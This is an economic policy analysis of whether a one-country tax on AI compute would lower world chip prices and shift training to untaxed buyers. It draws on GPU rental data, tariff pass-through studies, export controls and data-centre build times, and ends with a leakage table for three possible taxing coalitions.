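In the latest cycle, memory makers lost money and cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent, and prices for flash memory, used for storage, rose by over 300 per cent. Weak demand was followed by underinvestment and then very high prices, which fits the argument that a fall in demand eventually makes chips more expensive.

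But the sequence can happen without learning or economies of scale. Memory makers misjudged future demand, and AI companies then wanted far more memory than anyone had planned for. A lasting compute tax would lower demand in later years too, so chip makers could build less without causing a shortage. The tax would end up raising prices only if chip makers cut capacity by more than the tax cut demand. After so many bankruptcies, they might well be that cautious, at least for a while. A bust that drove out one of the three remaining producers would have a more lasting effect, but that is very unlikely with SK hynix's operating margin at 80 per cent.

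A heavy tax could cause a glut of chips followed by a shortage, and the glut is the more immediate concern. Many of the plants that TSMC and SK hynix are building will open in 2027 and 2028. If the tax took effect then, their output could reach the market as orders fell. Owners would keep running factories they had already paid for, and phone and PC makers might not buy the surplus, so the supply elasticity could stay near zero for more than a year. Untaxed developers could buy chips cheaply during the glut and keep using them through any later shortage.

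New contracts may soften the memory industry's booms and busts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that the boom-and-bust cycle is, for now, giving way to a business based on contracts and limited supply. Buyers have not yet had to honour these contracts through a downturn, and SK hynix's signed agreements leave up to half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 uncovered. If prices fell sharply, chips not covered by contracts would probably get cheaper first.

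### Announcing the tax early

Advance notice would let chip makers adjust before the tax began. With about a year's notice, they could order less packaging equipment and leave some clean rooms empty. With three years' notice, they could also choose not to start some factories. The tax would then begin in conditions closer to the lower rows of the table, with a smaller fall in the chip price and less leakage.

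If the tax applied to chip purchases, companies in the taxed country would try to buy chips before it took effect. With supply nearly fixed, they could get more only by outbidding others, so untaxed developers would temporarily get fewer. Once the tax began, the early buyers would need fewer new chips for a while, and the price would fall further than without the rush. Chip makers might also mistake the rush for lasting demand and expand production.

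A tax on hours of use would apply equally to chips bought before it took effect, so buyers would have no reason to stockpile. Orders would fall as soon as buyers believed the announcement, because they would owe the tax for most of the working life of a chip bought a year before it began. Chips could therefore become cheaper abroad before the government had collected any tax or reduced the use of existing chips at home.

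To limit the rush to buy chips before a purchase tax starts, a government could announce the tax years ahead but apply it retroactively to chips bought after the announcement. It would still have to convince chip makers that it would impose the tax. If they cancelled factories and the government then dropped the tax, chips would be scarcer in every country until the industry could build new ones.

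## What past demand shocks and tariffs did to chip prices

No government has levied a compute tax large enough to affect the chip market, but demand for chips has dropped suddenly before. Two sharp falls in cryptocurrency mining released millions of graphics cards, and in early 2026 Nvidia briefly lost most of the market it expected to have in China. American tariffs also show whether sellers cut their pre-tax prices when a single country taxes their goods.

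### Cryptocurrency mining and graphics cards

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running calculations on graphics cards (GPUs made mainly for video games). These miners competed with gamers for the cards. China's crackdown on mining in mid-2021 removed some of the miners' demand in one country only, so it is the closest past case to a one-country compute tax.

Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, tracks the average monthly prices of three Nvidia cards. Over June and July 2021, the RTX 3070 and RTX 3080 each lost about 25 per cent and the RTX 3090 about 19 per cent. Harper connects this to miners' revenue per unit of computing power, which fell by 47 per cent from May to June. But China's mining ban should have raised that figure, because the remaining miners shared the same rewards after Chinese miners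 switched off their machines. Revenue must have dropped because the coin's price or its transaction fees fell, which would have reduced demand for cards in every country.

The relief for gamers was brief. By September, TechPowerUp was reporting renewed upward pressure on card prices, even though miners were reselling their hardware. Nvidia was about to halve that month's shipments of two popular models, and TSMC had raised its wafer prices.

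Ethereum then ended mining altogether on 15 September 2022, when a change known as the Merge switched it to proof-of-stake, which confirms transactions without mining hardware. Harper's personal blog post, *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), estimates that roughly 20 million GPUs had been mining until then. He values them at $7.19 billion, or 30 per cent of a $23.9 billion world market for GPUs. That is about $360 a card, so he seems to be comparing all the miners' cards with a single year of sales. He expected 16 per cent of the equipment to move to other coins. If miners had sold the rest, used cards worth about a quarter of a year's sales would have reached the market.

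Most of the price fall came before the Merge. All three cards lost about 60 per cent between August 2021 and August 2022. Harper notes that prices kept falling through the summer even as mining revenue recovered, and that many miners sold ahead of the Merge. Cao, in *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’*, also describes two months of plunging prices beforehand. This fits the earlier point about announcing a compute tax, that owners who expect a use to end have reason to sell before it does.

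Several other things pushed card prices down that year. Disrupted supply during the pandemic had driven some cards to almost double their recommended price, according to TechSpot, and prices had been falling since a cryptocurrency crash in May 2022. Mujtaba's *Hours Into The ETH Merge, NVIDIA GeForce & AMD Radeon Graphics Card* reports more price cuts within hours of the Merge but adds that Nvidia and AMD were also correcting their inventories. A seller quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, blamed the coronavirus for weak computer sales. These accounts don't show how much of the 60 per cent was due to mining.

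The episode shows that when the old users of durable hardware leave, new users buy it for less. But the Merge ended one use of GPUs everywhere, so there were no miners in an "untaxed" country to buy the cards for the same purpose. That makes it more like a worldwide tax on training that exempts inference than a one-country tax. A one-country tax on hours of use could also free up old accelerators, but few gamers or small firms could run a data-centre rack, so there would be far fewer possible buyers.

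### Nvidia's stalled H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump indicated that Nvidia could sell the H200, part of its older Hopper generation, to China. Nvidia expected demand for more than one million chips, and suppliers prepared to deliver as early as March, according to a *Financial Times* report excerpted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put demand at $40–50 billion if supply were not limited.

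By late February, Nvidia had American licences to ship only "small amounts". On 5 March the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had switched TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. CNAS's account is probably not independent confirmation, since it quotes the same unnamed person as the newspaper.

The move was also at least partly reversed. On 17 March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). The published accounts do not include the number of wafers that changed use in between.

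None of these accounts mentions a price cut. The *Financial Times*'s source thought the change could speed up Vera Rubin deliveries, so any gain to other buyers came as a shorter wait. This is what we would expect from a seller with a backlog, as in the earlier rationing example. TechInsights had considered the reverse case in December. It argued that Chinese buyers would compete directly with existing customers, and that the extra demand could let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the 25 per cent surcharge that Washington planned to take on H200 sales. Nvidia may have shipped too few chips to test this forecast.

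Capacity probably did not shift one-for-one from the H200 to Vera Rubin. TechInsights places the H200 on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, whereas Vera Rubin uses 3-nanometre lines. TSMC can convert some equipment, and the two products also compete for packaging, but cancelling an H200 does not immediately let TSMC make another Vera Rubin chip. The same difficulty in shifting production would slow leakage from a compute tax that fell mostly on one generation of chips.

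Nvidia would have more trouble replacing demand lost to an American compute tax. American customers were already waiting for the capacity it shifted away from China, but after an American tax, foreign customers would have to make up for lost demand in the largest market.

### GPU rents from 2023 to December 2026

Rental prices change more often than Nvidia's own prices and are the best public record of what computing costs. The longest series comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as an hourly average of rents from large clouds, neoclouds and online marketplaces, weighted towards the large clouds. For the H100, the main Nvidia accelerator of the first AI boom, SemiAnalysis also surveys contract prices. All figures below are in dollars per GPU-hour, and the ranges cover the middle half of the market.

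| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

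The long decline in H100 rents to 2025 happened because cloud companies were adding GPUs quickly and competing to keep them busy before newer chips arrived, not because demand fell. Most observers expected rents to keep dropping as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, did the same work more cheaply.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper GPUs, and half had none left. Supply also contributed to the shortage, because higher memory prices made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new deployments.

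Over those same six months the composite index hardly moved, going from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand GPUs usually keep prices fixed for long periods, so changes in demand first affect how many machines are idle. Anyone who followed only the composite would have missed one of the tightest markets in years. If a compute tax reduced demand, they could just as easily miss the slack, at least until providers decided they had too many idle machines and cut prices.

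SemiAnalysis also calls demand relatively inelastic for now, arguing that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost to use. This is a judgement rather than an estimate, and the firm sells price data and helps AI labs find GPUs. If the firm is right, a modest tax would free few chips, and a small price fall would not lead untaxed developers to buy many more.

Other measures differ on how large the 2026 rise was, and even on whether it happened. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents at neoclouds fell in 2025 and then rose by 15–20 per cent from January 2026, for the old A100 as well as the H100 and the newer B200. SemiAnalysis's composite probably doesn't show this rise because it gives more weight to the large clouds. CNAS, citing both companies, says that an H100 costs more to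 rent than it did several years ago. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices were slightly higher in April 2026 than in mid-2024, but still lower than in 2023.

The gap was wider by autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks posted rates for three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the middle group, which includes the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 and the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of these changes reflect which models and providers had listings that month. Even so, there was clearly no single rental price for compute that a tax could have lowered.

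Rents for the newest chips then started to fall. The data company Ornn's index of completed deals, reported in SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, shows that the B300 fell 24 per cent from its mid-October peak to $10.87 in late November. The H200 fell 16 per cent to $6.53 and the B200 fell 9 per cent to $9.07. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so $6.53 is hard to reconcile with $2.74 for an H100 a month earlier. The two indexes must cover quite different deals.

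Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said on 28 November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in making his prices look strong. But if he is right, developers who rent a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs are the first to gain from weak demand, while the large connected clusters that suit frontier training stay scarce.

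Press reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX are weaker evidence of a fall in demand, because they all rely on a private note from SemiAnalysis to its clients. The two companies had given conflicting accounts before the note appeared, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk said some days later that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. Until Anthropic or SpaceX publishes the terms, the story should not count as an observed fall in demand.

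Other signs also pointed to slower growth in demand. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that companies' spending on AI had slowed sharply even as their use of it surged, because a price war and cheap open models had cut the price of tokens. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that new American curbs on Chinese companies' access to chips may also leave more capacity for American labs. That would be the chip-price channel, with a ban instead of a tax and the United States as the untaxed side. But the curbs had been in force for less than two weeks when he wrote, and B300 rents had peaked a month before they began.

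### Did foreign sellers absorb US tariffs?

A tariff is a tax that one country puts on imports. As with a compute tax, sellers may cut their prices to absorb some of it, or buyers may pay it all. Economists have closely studied the American tariffs of 2018–19 and 2025. They typically compare how prices, excluding the tariff, changed for products and countries that faced different tariff increases, and report pass-through, the share of the tariff that buyers pay.

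| Study | Tariffs | Pass-through to US import prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues | 2018–19 | Almost full |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2018–19 | 80% |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2025 | 94%, later revised to 92% |
| Amiti and colleagues | January to August 2025 | 94% |
| Amiti and colleagues | November 2025 | 86% |
| WITA, weighted by trade | 2025 | 53% |

*Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2019) used prices collected at the border and found that importers bore almost all of the 2018–19 US tariffs, most of which fell on Chinese goods. But American exporters cut their prices on goods that other countries taxed in retaliation. So the response depends on the product and the seller, and one country's result may not apply to another.

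Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, measured the tariff that importers actually paid. At the end of September 2025 the official average rate was 27.4 per cent, but exemptions, shipping delays and evasion kept the actual rate at 14.1 per cent. Using the official rate would make exemptions look like low pass-through. They estimated pass-through at 94 per cent for 2025, then lowered the estimate to 92 per cent in the published version. A rougher check with a different set of prices gave 90–114 per cent for the ten sectors with the largest tariff increases, according to Chicago Booth.

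In their theory, as in the earlier formula for a monopolist, pass-through depends on how a seller's costs and margins respond when sales fall. Near-complete pass-through suggests that neither responded strongly for most goods within a year.

Sellers may absorb more of a tariff over time. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* that Americans bore nearly 90 per cent of the burden over the months to November 2025. KSL's *NY Fed report says Americans pay for almost all of Trump's tariffs* shows that this share fell from 94 per cent up to August to 86 per cent in November. Gopinath and Neiman also think their figure is higher for 2025 than for 2018–19 because they could follow prices for less time. But the New York Fed researchers' earlier work found that Americans bore 100 per cent of the burden in 2018–19, so the two teams disagree about whether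 sellers absorbed any of those tariffs.

WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock* contradicts all of this. According to the column, most studies give a tiny textile category the same weight as $82 billion of passenger cars. With each product weighted by its trade value, data from the 50 largest American trading partners show exporters absorbing about 47 per cent of the tariffs. A product's largest supplier to the US absorbs as much as 70 per cent on average, and small suppliers absorb nothing. Part of this apparent absorption could come from importers switching to cheaper models, which lowers the average price of a product category.

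The result for dominant suppliers is the most relevant to Nvidia. If Nvidia absorbed 70 per cent of a 20 per cent compute tax and charged every country the same, the world chip price would fall by 14 per cent, as much as in the earlier example with fixed supply. But the comparison is loose, because WITA's column ranks countries, not companies, and a country can dominate a product even when thousands of its firms compete with one another. A dominant seller with a queue of buyers also has less need to cut its price than a toy maker with unsold stock.

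Leakage can also be high when pass-through is high. In the competitive formula with all elasticities equal to 1, a country with 15 per cent of world demand would have 92.5 per cent of its tax passed through, similar to the tariff estimates. Its leakage rate would still be 46 per cent, because the small price cut reaches all buyers in other countries.

Buyers can also avoid a tariff on one country's goods by importing from another. China's share of American goods imports fell from 22 per cent at the end of 2017 to 8 per cent by September 2025, while India's and Vietnam's shares rose, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs*. If an importer buys the same product from Vietnam instead, world demand barely changes, so the world price would probably fall little. Buyers could not avoid a tax on accelerators from every country this way, so it would reduce demand more directly.

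Import data cannot show whether a seller who cut the American price also cut it elsewhere. But Gopinath and Neiman mention an International Monetary Fund finding that Japanese carmakers lowered prices on shipments to the United States relative to shipments to other markets. In the earlier example with spare capacity, this kind of regional pricing produced no leakage.

### Tariffs on semiconductors

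The United States has mostly kept chips out of its broad tariffs. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that the average tariff on semiconductors was 9 per cent in September 2025, compared with an official rate of 24 per cent, because Washington exempted various chips from the tariffs it announced that April. These exemptions also explain why the rate on goods from Taiwan, where TSMC is based, was 8 per cent instead of 28. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for American data centres.

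These exemptions cover most of the purchases that a compute tax would target. An American cloud company that imported accelerators for its own data centres owed little or nothing on the chips themselves, so the tariffs gave it little reason to buy fewer and gave Nvidia little reason to offer it a discount. There appears to be no published estimate of tariff pass-through for AI accelerators. Even a good estimate for 2026 would be hard to interpret, because memory costs were pushing up the price of the same hardware.

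### Why no episode isolates the effect of a tax

When demand fell and sellers had stock to clear, they cut prices for other buyers, as with graphics cards in 2022. When Nvidia had a backlog of orders in March 2026, it redirected production, and other customers stood to get their chips sooner. Rental companies adjusted how much capacity sat idle before they changed their posted prices. If a compute tax began during a shortage, its effects would therefore probably appear first in delivery times and contract renewals, and a researcher who watched only list prices might wrongly conclude that there had been no leakage.

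Growth would make the effect even harder to see. If demand for chips doubled in a year, as Nvidia's revenue has, it would recover from a 14 per cent cut in less than three months. Chip prices might never fall after a tax, even though they would be lower than they would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe what they would have been without the tax.

Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing people it affects with people it doesn't. The tariff studies can do this because different goods faced different rates. But if the chip-price channel works, a tax in one country changes the price for every buyer in the world, leaving no unaffected buyers to compare with. Tariff studies can miss wider effects too. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein point out that tariffs also raise the prices of goods made at home, which standard pass-through estimates largely leave out.

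In the cryptocurrency episodes, the fall in the coin's price and the end of the pandemic shortage reached every country at about the same time, so comparing Chinese and foreign card prices could not isolate the effect of the crackdown. In the H200 case, the lost demand may have returned within two weeks, too soon for anyone to cut investment. A permanent tax would give chip makers years to build less, and none of these episodes shows how much less they would build.

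Better price data will help only partly. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that the price-reporting agency Platts, part of S&P Global, launched 16 daily assessments of American GPU rents on 1 December 2026. They cover four Nvidia chips and quote prices per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. With a matching foreign series, researchers could see whether a tax made American and foreign rents diverge. But if chips sold at a single world price, a tax that lowered it would lower rents in both places, and that fall would look the same in the data as one caused by new supply.

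## Who could turn cheaper chips into more untaxed training

A fall in chip prices lowers the cost of building a data centre, and then perhaps the rent for the computers inside it. A developer can benefit only if it has legal access to the chips and enough power to run them. Each of these stages weakens the effect on training abroad. The developers best able to use extra chips for frontier training are mostly in the United States, which might be the country levying the tax, or in China, where American law restricts chip sales.

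### From the chip price to the cost of computing

Semiconductors account for about 54 cents of each dollar that companies spend on American data centres, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. At least 45 cents goes to chips in servers and about 9 cents to chips in storage equipment. If all these chips became 10 per cent cheaper, a new data centre would cost about 5.4 per cent less. If only the server chips did, the saving would be about 4.5 per cent. It would be smaller still if accelerators became cheaper but the ordinary processors and memory beside them did not.

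The effect on an hour of computing should be slightly larger, because chips need replacing long before the building does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper built on a financial model of data centres, spreads the cost of chips and other computer equipment over four years, and that of buildings, power and cooling over 15. It also cites an estimate that the equipment's annual depreciation is about seven times the annual cost of electricity. Combining these figures with CSIS's shares, chips account for roughly 64 per cent of annual costs, excluding interest and staff. A 10 per cent cut in chip prices would then make an hour of computing about 6 per cent cheaper.

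So if developers want 1 per cent more computing for each 1 per cent fall in its full cost, they will buy only about 0.6 per cent more chips for each 1 per cent fall in the chip price. The elasticity of 1 in the earlier leakage examples may therefore be too high for untaxed buyers.

Cloud customers would also have to wait, because posted rents change slowly and customers with fixed contracts get a lower rate only when they renew. If contracts lasted three years and expired evenly over time, a third of customers would have the new price after one year. There appears to be no public breakdown of actual contract lengths. But a start-up that signs its first contract after prices fall has no old contract to wait out, and new customers like this could account for much of the extra demand.

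While computing is scarce, cloud companies could also keep the saving from cheaper chips as profit. They would then have more reason to build capacity, but their customers would pay lower rents only once that capacity opened.

### Buyers shut out by export rules

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. If the United States levied the tax, the untaxed countries would account for about 22 per cent of new demand, with China making up almost half of that.

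Most Chinese buyers cannot freely buy more chips when prices fall, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A January 2026 rule lets officials consider sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that exporters must certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient. An American compute tax would reduce American demand, which could make that easier to certify. More chips might therefore be exported to China even if the rule stayed the same.

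Beijing also restricts chip imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. A discount from Nvidia would not release chips that Chinese companies can already pay for but cannot import.

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely prevents this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they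 know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already supplied such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. That is far too few for a frontier training run, but a Chinese start-up can still rent several hundred GPUs and benefit from lower rents like any other customer.

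The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company with a data centre in São Paulo could therefore still count on getting the extra chip, but the Brazilian developer in the earlier example could not. If the compute tax covered only machines in the United States, the foreign branches of American companies would be among the buyers best placed to use the discount. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud owners already held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

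The rule seems to have had a quick effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has stalled or collapsed since the rule appeared, according to a summary of its post (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Server shipments to four South-East Asian countries have stopped, according to the South Korean news outlet Chosun Biz. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt them and that banks have put related loans on hold. The $12.58 billion is one firm's count over about two weeks, and some of that business may resume once companies obtain licences.

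### Other ways for cheaper chips to reach China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the range on two methods whose results overlap substantially. In one, it collected allegations about chips that left the legal supply chain and adjusted for false and missed cases. In the other, it made a separate estimate from the number of sellers inside China and the volumes they handle.

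Other evidence points to a similar scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) uses customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if each were an H100 using about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

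A lower world price would probably increase smuggling only a little. If a chip costs $40,000 from Nvidia and $60,000 on the black market, a 10 per cent cut by Nvidia saves the smuggler $4,000, which is less than 7 per cent of what the Chinese buyer pays. The $20,000 premium covers risk and scarcity, which Nvidia's discount doesn't reduce. Easier availability may matter more, because Nvidia has less reason to question an unknown reseller closely or turn one away when unsold stock is building up.

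If new chips become cheaper, a Japanese cloud company may sell its older H100s sooner, and a chip on its second or third owner is probably harder to track than a new one. Chinese developers could also benefit without receiving any chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and run more of their inference overseas. If the new rule allows that overseas use, cheaper foreign computing would free some of their own chips for training.

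China's domestic chips form a partly separate market. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 without access to foreign memory. For buyers who can get only Huawei chips, the price depends mainly on Huawei's output and Chinese demand. The two markets are linked where smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's, and where Chinese chip makers can get foreign memory. A compute tax that left memory makers with unsold high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei only if export controls on that memory failed.

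### Power, permits, money and staff

A buyer who can legally get the chips still needs a data centre to run them. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. These are estimates for a typical large project in a fairly favourable location, and actual times vary widely.

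The grid causes much of the delay. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes up to five. Transmission lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. More than half of South Korea's recent grid upgrades have run late. Some companies install gas turbines on site to start sooner, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this only a partial solution.

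Their model also gives a rough value for a chip discount. A 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it, raises those servers' prices by 12 per cent and costs an American data centre $172 million over its life, while a three-month delay in opening costs $178 million. If a price cut has about the same effect in reverse, a foreign developer would gain roughly as much from a 12 per cent discount on those servers as from opening three months earlier. A discount on chips in all servers would be worth somewhat more. The model relies mostly on public data and many contestable assumptions, but even with a wide margin of error, cheaper chips would do little to make up for the lack of a grid connection.

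Access to finance and skilled workers may limit the Gulf states in particular. The Emirates rank first of ten countries for returns in the model's baseline, which leaves out the recent war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Some developers changed their rules on working on site, and power engineers and construction managers may now demand hazard pay. In a prolonged-war scenario, the Emirates fall to sixth place, with returns 7.8 per cent below those in the United States.

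Some foreign data centres could use extra chips at once. Power was the most common limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS finds that chip supply had become the tighter constraint by 2026. Owners waiting for chips could fill their finished buildings sooner. Others could replace old accelerators with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. But untaxed buyers would respond weakly in the first year or two, and more strongly as new sites opened.

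### How much would go to frontier training

There appears to be no recent measurement of how the world's compute is split between training and inference, so the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, although their share is rising. Those labs also use part of their compute to serve customers. If, for example, frontier labs got 40 per cent of extra compute and used half of that for training, a fifth of the extra compute would go to frontier training.

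Outside the United States the share is likely to be much lower. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. The database doesn't include every model, but it is unlikely to have missed a large frontier developer in a third country. If the United States taxed compute and export controls were effective, most of the discounted chips would go to countries where companies mainly run models, adapt existing ones or train smaller ones.

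Newer hardware may strengthen this tendency. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity. Chips have therefore improved faster at serving AI agents than at plain arithmetic, partly through better memory and connections between chips. The evidence is weak, however, because training and inference overlap so much.

The total could still be large enough to matter. In the middle case below, an American tax increases untaxed purchases by 1.7 per cent of world compute. Google's TPUs alone added computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, 1.7 per cent of a year's TPU output is about 140,000 H100s, and the same percentage of all accelerators would be considerably more. One buyer with that many chips in one place could attempt a serious training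 run, but most buyers could not if the chips were split among dozens of them in different countries, each getting a few thousand more than planned.

The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. In the same middle case, untaxed buyers get 7.8 per cent more compute than they would without the tax, which equals about one month of that growth. World purchases fall by the same percentage, so the tax also delays growth in world purchases by only about a month.

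### Three possible coalitions

The table applies the competitive leakage formula to current shares of compute, under these assumptions:

- The United States accounts for 78 per cent of world demand, the European Union for 5, China for 10 and all other countries for 7. The EU figure is an upper limit, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its 2025 share below 5 per cent. The figures cover slightly different periods, and compute stands in for chip purchases.
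- The wide coalition consists of the United States, the EU and other countries with 2 per cent of demand, which makes 85 per cent in total. China stays outside.
- The tax is 20 per cent of the chip price and covers training and inference alike.
- Demand elasticities are 1 for all buyers.
- Supply elasticities are 0.2, 1 and 3, taken from the earlier ranges for the first year, the middle period and the long run.
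- Sellers compete at one world price, they do not ration chips, and no work relocates.

Changes in compute are percentages of the world total before the tax. The last column excludes China's 10 per cent from the market, as if Chinese buyers could get no foreign chips.

| Who levies the tax | Supply elasticity | World price | Untaxed compute | World compute | Leakage rate | Leakage rate without China |
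|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 | −13.0% | +2.9 | −2.6 | 52% | 40% |
| United States | 1 | −7.8% | +1.7 | −7.8 | 18% | 12% |
| United States | 3 | −3.9% | +0.9 | −11.7 | 7% | 4% |
| European Union | 0.2 | −0.83% | +0.79 | −0.17 | 83% | 83% |
| European Union | 1 | −0.50% | +0.48 | −0.50 | 49% | 49% |
| European Union | 3 | −0.25% | +0.24 | −0.75 | 24% | 24% |
| Wide coalition | 0.2 | −14.2% | +2.1 | −2.8 | 43% | 22% |
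| Wide coalition | 1 | −8.5% | +1.3 | −8.5 | 13% | 5% |
| Wide coalition | 3 | −4.3% | +0.6 | −12.8 | 5% | 2% |

Export controls reduce leakage most under the wide coalition, because China makes up two-thirds of the demand outside it. Blocking Chinese buyers also lowers the price a little further for everyone else. Under an American tax with a supply elasticity of 1, the price falls by 8.7 per cent instead of 7.8. China gets some chips through smuggling and licences, so the true leakage rate should lie between the last two columns.

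If Europe imposes the tax and the supply elasticity is 1, about 40 of every 100 chips that European buyers give up go to the United States. Far more American than European companies train frontier models, so the tax could move chips from European inference to American frontier training. The quantity is small, but a tax meant to slow frontier development could slightly speed it up.

The first-year rows probably overstate leakage, because they assume that untaxed buyers can expand as easily in the first year as in the long run. If a lack of powered buildings cut those buyers' elasticity of demand to 0.2, leakage from an American tax would fall from 52 to 18 per cent at the lowest supply elasticity. If supply were completely fixed, leakage would still be 100 per cent, but far fewer chips would move to untaxed buyers. The price would fall until American buyers bought most of the chips they would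 otherwise have given up, and untaxed compute would rise by 0.8 per cent of the world total instead of 3.4.

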